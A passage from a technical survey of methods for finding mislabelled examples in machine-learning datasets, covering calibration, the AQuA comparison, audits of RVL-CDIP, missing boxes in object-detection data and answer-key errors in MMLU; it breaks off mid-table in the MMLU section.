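A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration adjusts the probabilities after training. It can change a ranking only if it adjusts them differently for different labels, for example by raising the probabilities for a rare class.

Klie and colleagues tested calibration with four methods on each of the three kinds of labels. Calibration improved results by a statistically significant amount in two of the twelve combinations: confident learning on whole texts, and label probability on phrases. Individual scores rose by up to about 10 percentage points, but some fell.

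Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, found that calibration significantly improved all four detectors they tested on 19 text and tabular datasets. However, they used a different measure: they discarded the most suspicious labels, trained a new classifier on the rest and recorded its loss on a clean test set. A detector can score better on this measure by keeping correct examples that the classifier needs, even if it finds no more errors.

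Part of the benefit of calibration came from rare classes. In a collection of text messages, about a tenth of which were spam, the five most suspicious labels without calibration were all "spam", and three of them were correct. With calibration, the top five included two spam messages labelled as legitimate. The main experiments used correctly labelled data to calibrate and to decide how many labels to discard. When the calibration data also contained errors, calibration did not improve the detectors on average.

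### A measure that rewards flagging nothing

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods on images, text, tables and time series, with four kinds of inserted errors. The neighbour vote of Zhu and colleagues ranked first. CINCER, which uses a margin and asks an expert about suspicious labels, was a close second. Area under the margin ranked third and confident learning last.

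This ranking depends heavily on the measure, *weighted F1*, which averages the F1 scores for the errors and for the correct labels in proportion to how common each is. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector that flags nothing has an F1 score of 0 for the errors and 0.947 for the correct labels, so its weighted F1 is 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85.

A detector that never flags anything would score 75.8%, averaged over the study's noise rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. Under uniform noise, area under the margin scored between 75.0% and 76.0% on 15 of 16 datasets, which suggests that it flagged very little. The neighbour vote, the best method overall, scored between 73% and 85%. When Goswami and colleagues switched to plain accuracy, the difference between CINCER and area under the margin disappeared.

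The poor result for area under the margin does not contradict the image tests, where the same score ranked labels well, because a score can rank labels well even when its threshold is badly chosen. The success of the neighbour vote is also compatible with the failure of the neighbour score in the text study, because the vote compares the neighbours' labels with the given label.

Confident learning, by contrast, seems to have flagged far too many labels. On CIFAR-10 without any inserted errors, removing the labels it flagged lowered the next classifier's weighted F1 from 74% to 46%. Weak classifiers may be part of the reason. On a dataset of crop types, where the classifiers reached only 39% even without inserted errors, confident learning had a detection score of 16% under uniform noise.

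Cleaning with the other three methods had little effect on the scores of classifiers trained afterwards. With uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the classifiers' average score was 63.2% without cleaning and 63.4% after the neighbour vote. Goswami and colleagues conclude that most of the models were already robust to the inserted errors, so accuracy after cleaning is not a reliable measure of how many errors a method found.

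### Why inserted errors favour some methods

Inserted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones, even with a perfect classifier. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 photographs in ten classes have a wrong label, and that the classifier has learned exactly how often each kind of photograph receives each label. Under uniform noise, the classifier gives every correct label a probability of 0.8 and every wrong one about 0.022. The corresponding losses are 0.22 and 3.81, so reviewing the 2,000 photographs with the highest losses finds every error.

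Now suppose that annotators never mislabel the 6,000 easy photographs but give half of the 4,000 difficult ones the label of a similar class. There are still 2,000 errors, but on the difficult photographs the model gives both the right and the wrong label a probability of 0.5, and therefore a loss of 0.69, so 2,000 reviews would find only about half of the errors. A better model of the labelling process would not help, because this one already predicts the correct probability of each label.

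Inserted errors can also change which method performs best, if they follow the pattern that a method assumes. Uniform noise suits the neighbour vote, which needs errors in neighbouring labels to be independent. Paired noise suits confident learning's count matrix, which assumes class-conditional errors. On CIFAR-10 with paired noise, the count matrix missed 23% of the errors and plain disagreement missed 33%. On the human labels in the aggregate version of CIFAR-10N, however, the count matrix missed 52% and plain disagreement missed 30%.

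Some researchers try to make inserted errors more realistic. For one of its tests, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* trains a reference network and inserts label errors between the classes that the network confuses. This makes the wrong labels more plausible, but every photograph in a class still has the same chance of an error, however hard it is to recognise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* degrades the inputs, making some ambiguous, and checks how closely the resulting labels match the spread of human answers.

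In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) tested many detectors on datasets with uniform label noise and on datasets labelled by imperfect rules. They warn that testing only on inserted errors can mislead. One of the rules labels a film review "positive" if it contains the word "pleasant". Its mistakes depend on the text, as many human errors do. A classifier can learn the rule from the labels and then agree with the wrong label on a review that calls a film "far from pleasant".

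## Systematic errors: the RVL-CDIP document collection

A labelling rule makes the same mistake every time, and people can too, especially when nobody has defined the categories. RVL-CDIP, released in 2015 without category definitions, is a large example. It holds 400,000 scanned pages, 25,000 in each of 16 categories such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents that American tobacco companies disclosed in lawsuits. It is unclear who assigned the labels, though library staff probably did when indexing the archive.

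For their 2026 audit, Larson and Leach had every page checked by hand. RVL-CDIP is therefore one of the few large collections where we can compare a detector's flags with a judgement on every label.

### Definitions written afterwards

To write their criteria, Larson and Leach read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what they found. When the same kind of page appeared in two categories, they counted how often it appeared in each. Cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget".

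Seven student volunteers then reviewed the pages over about two years, in batches of 1,000, each from a single category. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the criteria for its label. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers. A page got a new label if it clearly fitted another category.

On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the reviewers' agreement had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, which is conventionally considered substantial. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The five categories included "letter" and "memo" but not "budget", "invoice" or "form", which also had many errors.

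### One page in ten

The reviewers found a problem with 10.5% of the labels. These are the rates for some of the categories:

| Given label | Fits no category | Fits another category | Fits several | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Email | 8.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
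| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 5.17% | 3.84% | 1.49% | 10.5% |

The total excludes another 1% of pages, which remained unclear. The error rate is 9.0% without the ambiguous pages, which fit several categories, including the labeled one.

Many of the errors run in one direction. Of the 3,878 "letter" pages the reviewers relabeled, 3,253 (84%) became "memo", while only 92 "memo" pages became "letter". Errors between other classes run in both directions. For example, the reviewers moved 1,846 pages from "invoice" to "budget" and 1,499 from "budget" to "invoice".

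Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, found the same pattern in a smaller collection from the same archive. Of the documents labelled as letters, 24% had the wrong label, mostly because they were memos, compared with 0.5% of those labelled as memos. This suggests that the confusion began in the archive's own indexing, though the evidence is not fully independent because the two reviews share two authors and use similar criteria.

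### When most labels of a kind are wrong

When annotators labelled 60% of the wolves photographed in snow "husky", ranking by loss put the correct labels first. In general, if a share *w* of the pages that a classifier cannot tell apart carries one wrong label and the rest carry the right one, the classifier learns those shares as its probabilities. The loss of a wrong label then exceeds that of a correct one by

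$$-\ln w - \big(-\ln(1-w)\big) = \ln\frac{1-w}{w}$$

The wrong labels therefore stand out only if *w* is below one half. With more than two classes, the true label needs to be the most common one among pages of that kind, but it can be on fewer than half of them.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" if, for every instance, the most likely given label is also the most likely true label. The paper proves that the best possible classifier for the noisy labels is then also the best for the true labels, and that no weaker condition guarantees this.

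A low overall error rate does not ensure that the condition holds everywhere. Here is an invented collection of 10,000 memos:

| Kind of memo | Pages | Labelled "letter" | Labelled "memo" | Labels that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paper | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 | the 90 wrong ones |
| Company letterhead | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | the 200 correct ones |

Only 890 of the 10,000 labels (8.9%) are wrong, but a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of page disagrees with 290 labels, of which 90 are wrong, so its precision is 31% and its recall 10%. A cruder classifier that could not detect the letterhead would treat all the pages as one kind and disagree with exactly the 890 wrong labels.

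Theoretical results on learning from noisy labels depend on the same condition. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) studied two-class problems where the noise rate varies between instances but does not depend on the true class. They showed that if this rate is below one half everywhere, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) proved that in the general case, without clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an excess error below an amount proportional to the average noise rate. Adding more noisy labels does not remove this limit, just as adding more letterhead memos with the same labels would not help in the example.

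In RVL-CDIP, only about 12% of the pages that the reviewers judged to be memos are labelled "letter". These errors would be easy to find if they were spread evenly over all memos, but the models' behaviour suggests that errors in the collection are far from evenly spread. LayoutLMv3, which reads a page's text, layout and image, predicted the original wrong label for 75.8% of the relabelled test pages and the corrected label for 15.7%.

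### Stamped codes and duplicate pages

A classifier can treat pages as one kind even when their contents differ. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped identification codes on the documents, and 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP have one. Documents with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label. A classifier that used only features of the codes matched 69% of the test labels.

Models use these codes mostly on pages whose content does not support the label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models' agreement with the labels fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on pages that were unclear or had no single correct category, and by 2 to 4 points on the other pages. Erasing the codes before training a detector might expose more errors, but the test of confident learning used pages with codes.

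Duplicates also make out-of-sample predictions a weaker check on the labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near copy in the training set, either another scan of the same page or the same form with different entries. Among the relabelled test pages, 48% have one. If the copy has the same wrong label, the model has in effect trained on the page it is supposed to check.

### Confident learning against the full review

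To test confident learning, Larson and Leach took 11 kinds of models, trained each three times on the original training labels, and ran the cleanlab package with its default settings on the 40,000 test pages. They counted 4,719 test labels (11.8%) as wrong, including 402 that the review had left as unsure. The ranges below cover the 11 models:

| Rule | Pages selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
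| Confident learning | 2.2–6.6% | 40–57% | 11–23% |
| Plain disagreement | 5.2–11.3% | 38–53% | 24–38% |
| Lowest label-quality scores | 11.8% | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Random selection | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The flags are much better than chance, but they miss most of the errors, partly because confident learning flags too few pages. It estimated that 2.0–6.0% of the labels were wrong. Reviewers who continued down the ranking to 4,719 pages would find more errors, but would still miss at least 60% of all the errors. The package's default score is the probability of the given label, so this is in effect also a test of loss ranking.

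Under confident learning, LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the 11 models, had the highest precision (57%) and the lowest recall (10.5%). This fits the letterhead example, although much less accurate image models also missed more than three quarters of the errors.

Results varied between categories. These are averages over the 11 models:

| Given label | Wrong labels | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
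|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 69% | 12% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 64% | 15% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 48% | 30% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 69% | 5% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 29% | 40% |
| Resume | 1.5% | 1.6% | 39% | 32% |

A team that relied on the flags would conclude that "presentation" needed more attention than "letter", although "letter" has about five times as many wrong labels. Recall depends on whether the wrong labels form a majority among pages that the model represents similarly. A category's error rate alone does not determine recall, as the results for "form" and "email" show.

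One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that has never seen the labels. Larson and Leach gave the page images to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options, here the 16 category names. It matched 72.1% of all the test labels and 79.0% of those that the review had found correct. These figures imply that it disagreed with about 79% of the wrong labels, and that about a third of its disagreements were with wrong labels. Reviewers would have to read the 28% of pages where it disagreed with the label, which is more than under any rule in the table, so its recall is not directly comparable with theirs. Many of the false alarms probably arise because the category names describe their contents poorly. The "resume" category, for example, includes business cards.

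### Pages that belong in no category

About half of the problems in RVL-CDIP are pages that fit none of the 16 categories. The table of probabilities that describes the error process has one row for each possible true class, so it has no row for these pages. A classifier's probabilities still add up to one over the 16 categories, so it has to favour one of them. Confident learning either counts such a page under one of the categories or leaves it out.

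These pages can also form a local majority. The archive contains placeholder pages that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". RVL-CDIP has 494 pages containing the words "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE", and 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". The test set contains 54 of the 494 pages, and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. Comparing predictions with labels therefore flags only the 11 test pages with other labels, and the predicted replacement, "advertisement", is wrong for each of them.

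In the test of confident learning, recall was similar for pages without a corrected label (10–22%) and pages with one (11–26%). Most pages in the first group fit no category, and the rest include ambiguous and unclear ones. The two groups differ more in how well automatic correction would work. The model predicted the corrected label for 67–89% of the flagged pages that had one, so automatic correction would often work for them, but any automatic correction of a page that fits no category is wrong.

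Low confidence is not a reliable sign of such pages either. Larson and Leach collected 2,915 documents of other types, such as sheet music and court filings, and 1,002 newer documents that do fit the categories. For each of 13 models, they set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the fitting documents. At that threshold, even the best model accepted 59.5% of the documents of other types.

### A sample and a full count

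Before the full review, *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) had estimated the error rate from 1,000 pages per category. The estimate was 8.1% excluding pages that fit several categories and 9.8% including them, compared with 9.0% and 10.5% in the full review.

Larson, Lim and Leach describe the sample as test pages, but the later audit describes it as training pages. The discrepancy matters little, because the full count without ambiguous pages is 9.0% for the training set and 9.2% for the test set. Either way, the gap is larger than the sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points.

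Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns are visible only across many documents. For example, they had to see many pages before noticing that press releases are more common under "presentation" than under "news article". They add that their own growing familiarity with the collection may explain part of the difference.

Leaving out ambiguous pages, the "letter" category accounts for about nine tenths of the overall gap. Its error rate rose from 16.9% in the sample to 30.8% in the full count, while changes in the other 15 categories nearly cancel out. Within "letter", the share of pages that belong in another category rose only from 13.5% to 15.5%, but the share that fit no category rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. With 1,000 pages, chance would explain a difference of about two points. The reviewers therefore probably judged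 these pages more strictly the second time, and a larger sample judged in the original way would not have closed the gap.

### Model scores on corrected labels

The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%. A model with that score disagrees with the label on about 480 test pages, but the review found 3,677 test pages with wrong labels, not counting ambiguous ones. The model must therefore reproduce at least 87% of the wrong labels.

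Larson and Leach rescored several models after correcting 1,166 test labels and removing the pages that had no single correct label or were unclear:

| Model | Original test labels | Corrected test labels | Corrected, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Donut | 95.2% | 94.9% | not retrained |

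LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two strongest models on the original labels, were the only ones whose scores fell when the test labels changed, even though removing problem pages made the test easier. The word-frequency classifier's score rose because it had learned fewer of the label errors. It gave the corrected label to 34.6% of the relabelled pages, more than twice the share for LayoutLMv3.

Retraining on corrected labels helped more on documents from other sources. LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the 1,002 newer documents rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, mostly because it learned to recognise handwritten pages. Before retraining, it classified only 16–31% of those pages correctly, depending on the training run, and most of this weakness had not shown up on the original test set. After retraining, it classified 93% of them correctly.

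### How much depends on the criteria

Larson and Leach acknowledge that another team would draw some boundaries differently, and describe the one between letters and memos as often unclear. But the label error rate does not depend on that boundary alone. Accepting either label for every page that moved from "letter" to "memo" would lower the rate from 10.5% to 9.7%. Also accepting either label for the pages that moved between "invoice" and "budget" would lower it to about 8.9%.

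The count for cheques also depends on the choice of rule. The auditors treated "budget" as the correct label, and the opposite rule would have more than doubled the number of wrong cheque labels, because more cheques are labelled "budget". In such cases the auditors followed the majority label for that type of document, so a detector that learns the majority should agree with them. Errors are harder to detect when the criteria contradict the majority, as with the placeholder pages.

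The review probably missed errors more often than it marked correct labels as wrong. The lead rechecked every suspected error but only some of the labels that reviewers had accepted. Reviewers also saw the given label before they judged the page, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

The number of ambiguous pages is less certain because it depends heavily on the list of categories. Lim and colleagues found that 16.7% of the documents in the smaller collection fit several categories, compared with 1.5% in RVL-CDIP. The smaller collection's ten categories include a general "report" class, and many of the archive's reports are also memos.

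## Missing and misplaced boxes in object detection data

All the methods so far check whether a model agrees with a given label, but many errors in object detection leave no label to check. Annotators draw a rectangle, called a *bounding box*, around each object in a photograph and name the object's class. They may choose the wrong class, as in ordinary classification, but they may also put the box in the wrong place, draw one where there is no object, or overlook an object. An overlooked car has no given label, so these methods can't compute a loss or probability for it.

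A search for missing boxes has to start from the boxes that a trained detector predicts, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. If a predicted box matches no given box, either the detector is wrong or the annotators missed an object. Researchers decide whether two boxes match by computing their *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5 pixels, share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.33. A common threshold for a match is 0.5.

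### Four datasets annotated again

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers re-annotate four well-known collections. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday scenes, while KITTI and Cityscapes show streets. The work had three stages:

1. For each image and class, three annotators in turn mark every object with a point, including doubtful ones. Each sees the earlier points and adds any that are missing.
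2. One annotator draws a box around each marked object, and a second checks or corrects it.
3. At least 11 annotators name the class of each box or answer "can't solve". Ambiguous boxes get more votes, up to 44.

Experts then removed duplicate boxes. The final set contains the boxes where one class had a vote-based probability above 50%. In the Cityscapes training images, the annotators added objects but did not change the original boxes.

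| Dataset | Objects before | Objects after | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 (+60%) | 22,710 | 7,167 | 1,026 |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 (+40%) | 16,219 | 7,736 | 254 |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 (+9%) | 3,654 | 2,210 | 52 |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 (+5%) | 5,249 | 2,385 | 85 |

Missing boxes are the most common error in every dataset, and wrong classes are rare. When experts searched a sample of images for every visible object, they found that the original annotations had missed 11–42% of the objects and the new annotations had missed 4–12%.

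Some of the missing boxes are not errors under the datasets' own criteria. COCO allows a single box around a crowd, and KITTI has "don't care" regions, where the original annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled. About 71% of KITTI's missing boxes lie in these regions. Outside them, KITTI has about as many misplaced boxes (6,698) as missing ones (6,650).

Most of the missing objects are also small. Among errors on objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class has a probability of at least 80%, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. On COCO, this leaves 2,685 missing boxes and 3,497 misplaced ones. A box counts as missing if its IoU with every original box is at most 0.1, and as misplaced if it overlaps one by more than that but too little for a match. An overlooked person standing partly behind a labelled one can therefore count as a misplaced box.

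### Loss inspection, ObjectLab and MetaDetect

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) extended loss ranking to boxes. The method needs a two-stage detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second adjusts each box and predicts its class.

1. Add every given box to the proposed regions, so that the method checks each given label.
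2. Compute the first-stage loss of each region. It is high if the detector predicts an object where the labels show background, or the reverse, or if the region fits the given box badly.
3. Compute the second-stage loss, which is high if the predicted class or the adjusted box differs from the given one.
4. Add the two losses, keep only the highest-loss region where several overlap, and review the regions in descending order.

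The supporting proof assumes uniform noise in the class labels, which makes wrong labels easy to separate from correct ones by their loss. The proof does not cover boxes that annotators left out because an object was small or half hidden.

ObjectLab, which is part of the cleanlab package, scores whole images. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, use out-of-sample predictions from any detector to look for three kinds of error:

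- *Misplaced*: a given box scores low if it fits badly with the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class.
- *Wrong class*: a given box scores low if a prediction of another class, with a confidence above 95%, covers nearly the same area.
- *Overlooked*: a prediction with a confidence above 95% scores low if there is no given box of its class nearby.

For each kind of error, a weighted average combines the scores of all the boxes in the image and gives low scores more weight:

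$$\bar q = \sum_i w_i q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{1-q_i}}{\sum_j e^{1-q_j}}$$

Three boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of 0.48, which is between their plain average of 0.63 and their minimum of 0.1. The image's final score is the geometric mean of the three combined scores.

ObjectLab assumes that the detector's most confident predictions are right and that annotators do not draw boxes around nothing. It does not penalize an annotated box that the detector fails to predict. Tkachenko and colleagues report finding no superfluous boxes in the datasets they examined, but Schubert and colleagues found 14 among the 200 highest-loss regions in COCO and 75 among the 200 in KITTI. Many of the KITTI boxes probably marked objects that had disappeared behind something else, such as a bus, for several video frames.

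MetaDetect (2021) estimates whether a detector's predictions are correct, and Penquitt and colleagues adapted it to find label errors. A second model, made of many small decision trees, learns to distinguish predictions that match an annotated box from those that do not. It then scores predictions that were not in its training data. An unmatched prediction with a high score may indicate a label error, because it resembles predictions that usually match a box. This assumes that the annotators missed objects of a kind they normally label. If they regularly leave out distant cars, the second model learns to give predictions of distant cars low scores.

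### A comparison on real errors

The re-annotation made it possible to test these methods on tens of thousands of real errors. As a baseline, Penquitt and colleagues took all the detector's unmatched predictions and ranked them by the detector's own confidence. They counted a suggestion as correct if its IoU with a real error was at least 0.1, since a rough location is enough for a reviewer. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

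$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Each figure is for the threshold that gives the highest F1, and someone who doesn't already know which annotations are wrong could only guess that threshold.

| Method | KITTI | COCO | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 59% | 44% | 44% | 34% |
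| ObjectLab | 37% | 31% | 26% | 30% |
| MetaDetect | 24% | 31% | 36% | 28% |
| Loss inspection (different detector) | 23% | 19% | 10% | 26% |

The simple baseline beat all three methods on all four datasets. On KITTI, it found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. Some ranking is essential. Checking every unmatched prediction would find nearly all the errors, but on COCO only about one in 50 of those predictions would point to a real error.

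The comparison used ObjectLab in a way its designers did not intend. To get a score for each box, Penquitt and colleagues multiplied the detector's confidence by one minus the image's ObjectLab score. All the boxes in an image get the same factor, so ObjectLab could change a box's rank only relative to boxes in other images.

Loss inspection also used a different detector, Cascade R-CNN, which has the stages this method needs. The other methods used Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text prompt. When all the methods used Cascade R-CNN, the baseline's F1 score fell to 29% on KITTI, 25% on COCO and 10% on Pascal VOC, but only to 33% on Cityscapes. ObjectLab then led on COCO with 28%, and all four methods scored between 9% and 10% on Pascal VOC. Loss inspection remained last on the other three datasets, but much closer to the rest.

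On three of the four datasets, the choice of detector therefore mattered more than the choice of method. On COCO and Pascal VOC, Grounding DINO was the more accurate detector. On KITTI, it matched the original labels less closely than Cascade R-CNN (25% average precision against 54%), but its confidence scores were far better at identifying annotation errors. This is probably because Cascade R-CNN, which was trained on KITTI's labels, learned which objects the annotators leave out, whereas Grounding DINO was not adapted to the dataset. Similarly, Reiss and colleagues found more errors in CoNLL-2003 with models that reproduced its labels less closely.

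Using the given labels to improve the ranking can bring the problem back. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026) linked detected objects with similar features, spread the given labels along the links, and combined the result with Grounding DINO's confidence. Compared with confidence alone, the combination barely changed the F1 score on COCO and Cityscapes but lowered it from 57% to 42% on KITTI. They explain that spreading the labels also spreads the original annotators' bias, which does most harm where the original and new annotations differ most.

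The ranking of the methods also depends on which errors are counted. With Grounding DINO and the stricter list of larger and clearer errors, MetaDetect had the highest F1 score on KITTI (41%, against 29% for confidence) and narrowly led on COCO and Pascal VOC. This fits MetaDetect's assumption, because the stricter list leaves out the small objects that annotators often skip.

### Why the methods had looked better on inserted errors

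In their tests, Schubert and colleagues altered 20% of the boxes, split equally among deleted, misplaced, misnamed and extra boxes. With one of their two detectors, loss inspection reached an F1 score of 96% on handwritten letters pasted into photographs and 57% on street scenes. The street-scene score fell to 36% when the training labels contained errors too.

Wrong classes, which the method's proof covers, made up a quarter of the inserted errors but only about 1% of the real ones in COCO. The comparison on real errors also has no category for superfluous boxes, so flagging one normally counts as a false alarm. This may have lowered loss inspection's score on KITTI, where most of the errors that Schubert and colleagues found were superfluous boxes.

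Random deletions also affect different objects than human omissions do. A program that deletes boxes at random removes those around large, clearly visible objects as well as difficult ones. In COCO, about 80% of the boxes that people left out belong to objects less than 40 pixels tall, which are also hard for detectors. As in classification, people's errors are concentrated on instances where the model is less reliable.

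Loss inspection has a further problem with missing boxes. It checks every given box, so a correctly labelled object that the detector overlooks gets a very high loss. When Schubert and colleagues looked for real errors, many of the highest-ranked regions were such objects. Only 24.5% of the top 200 regions in COCO and 11.5% in Pascal VOC contained an error, and only one of the errors was a missing box. When the researchers kept only regions away from any given box, these figures rose to 61% and 71.5%, and all the errors were missing boxes. They did this because they already knew that missing boxes were common in both datasets.

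ObjectLab showed a smaller gap between inserted and real errors in its designers' tests. The researchers inserted errors into 22% of the images in a set of computer-generated street scenes. With the stronger of two detectors, 89 of the 100 lowest-scoring images in that set had errors, compared with 49 of 100 in a part of COCO where about 12% of the images had real errors. Some of that difference comes from the lower error rate in the COCO images.

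### Training a detector on invented errors

Instead of designing a score by hand, one can train a network to recognise errors. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, do this in four steps:

1. Treat the existing labels as correct and alter some of them, typically with a probability of 20% per object. Each change deletes an object's label, gives it a wrong class or adds a label where there is no object. Record every change.
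2. Train an ordinary model on the dataset's original task and collect its predictions.
3. Train a second network to mark the recorded changes. Its input consists of the photograph, the altered labels, the first model's predictions and usually a map of where the labels and predictions differ.
4. Give the second network the original labels instead of the altered ones, and review whatever it marks.

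With inserted errors, the trained network reached an F1 score of 57% on Pascal VOC and 61% on COCO. Ranking unmatched predictions by confidence scored 44% and 51%, and loss inspection scored 23% and 26%. The confidence baseline also beat loss inspection here, so real errors cannot fully explain its lead in the later comparison. Schubert and colleagues had found that loss inspection did better, but they seem to have ranked all predictions by confidence, including those that matched a given box.

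The test on real errors used Cityscapes in its original form, where each pixel has a class and there are no boxes:

| Errors in Cityscapes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | 40% | 96% | 57% |
| Real | 7% | 70% | 12% |

On the real errors, an older method based on the model's uncertainty did almost as well, with an F1 score of 11.5%. The 459 known errors came from reviewing the suggestions of the same two methods, so the list is incomplete. The true precision may be higher than measured, and the true recall is probably lower.

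The researchers also checked the network's more confident suggestions in 200 random images from each of the two box datasets. In COCO, 35 of 85 suggestions identified real errors (41%), and in Pascal VOC, 13 of 70 did (19%).

The second network seems to rely mainly on differences between the labels and the first model's predictions. Its F1 score on inserted errors in Cityscapes rose slightly, from 56.7% to 57.6%, when the researchers left the photograph out of its input. If the first model has learned to overlook the same objects as the annotators, the second network has no difference to find.

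The method assumes that invented errors resemble real ones. This is unlikely for small objects, because in Cityscapes the researchers altered only objects covering at least 800 pixels, so that the errors would be visible. The method also treats the existing labels as correct, so every object that the original annotators overlooked becomes a training example of a place without an error. In a dataset with as many unlabelled objects as KITTI, this would train the network to ignore the errors it is supposed to find.

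## Wrong answer keys in language-model benchmarks: MMLU

In two of the earlier cases, Jev 1.13 on scanned documents and Grounding DINO on street scenes did well at exposing errors in labels they had not been trained on. Large language models can do the same for question-based tests, but these tests are also used to evaluate large language models, which creates a problem.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources. Each question has four options, one of which is marked correct in the answer key. The marked option is the given label, and a model's score is the share of questions where it picks that option.

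A language model can answer MMLU questions using what it has learned elsewhere, without being trained on the answer key, so it need not learn the key's systematic errors.

This advantage comes with two risks. The model's training data may include the benchmark and its wrong answers, so the model's answers are not necessarily out-of-sample predictions. Models from different companies are also trained on similar texts, so they may all give the same wrong answer to a question whose key is right.

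*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, 2025) divides flawed questions into those that are ambiguous, those with a wrong answer key, and those with a grading fault, such as a program rejecting "4.00" because the key is "4". People have checked a large sample of MMLU questions by hand.

### MMLU-Redux: 5,700 questions checked by people

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a set of 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked each question for errors, looking up the original source where they could find it. They first judged whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one option was correct and whether it matched the answer key.

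More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. Because the subjects differ in size, the estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, or roughly 900 questions. Virology had the most errors, in 57 of 100 questions. About a third of its questions had a wrong key, often on easy questions, which suggests that a program had parsed the source incorrectly.

The other errors vary. In some college chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A and the real option D was missing. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include. Some law and accounting questions assume American rules without saying so, so whether the key is right depends on which country's rules the reader applies.

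The reference labels are less certain in some subjects than in others. Three annotators compared their judgements in five subjects, and their agreement on whether a question had an error ranged from a kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

Errors on this scale make scores hard to interpret. Ten leading models scored 55–60% on all the virology questions and 86–93% on those without errors. The largest Llama 3.1 model rose from eighth of the ten on all the questions to joint first on the error-free ones. But only 43 of the sampled virology questions had no error, so first and fifth place differ by only one question.

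### Asking a model whether a question is sound

Gema and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically. They asked four language models to label each question "ok" or "not ok". Some prompts included two examples of each kind of error, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some added five related paragraphs from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages. The main measure was the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

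$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are some of the better results:

| Model | Help given | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | web passages | 28% | 22% | 25% |
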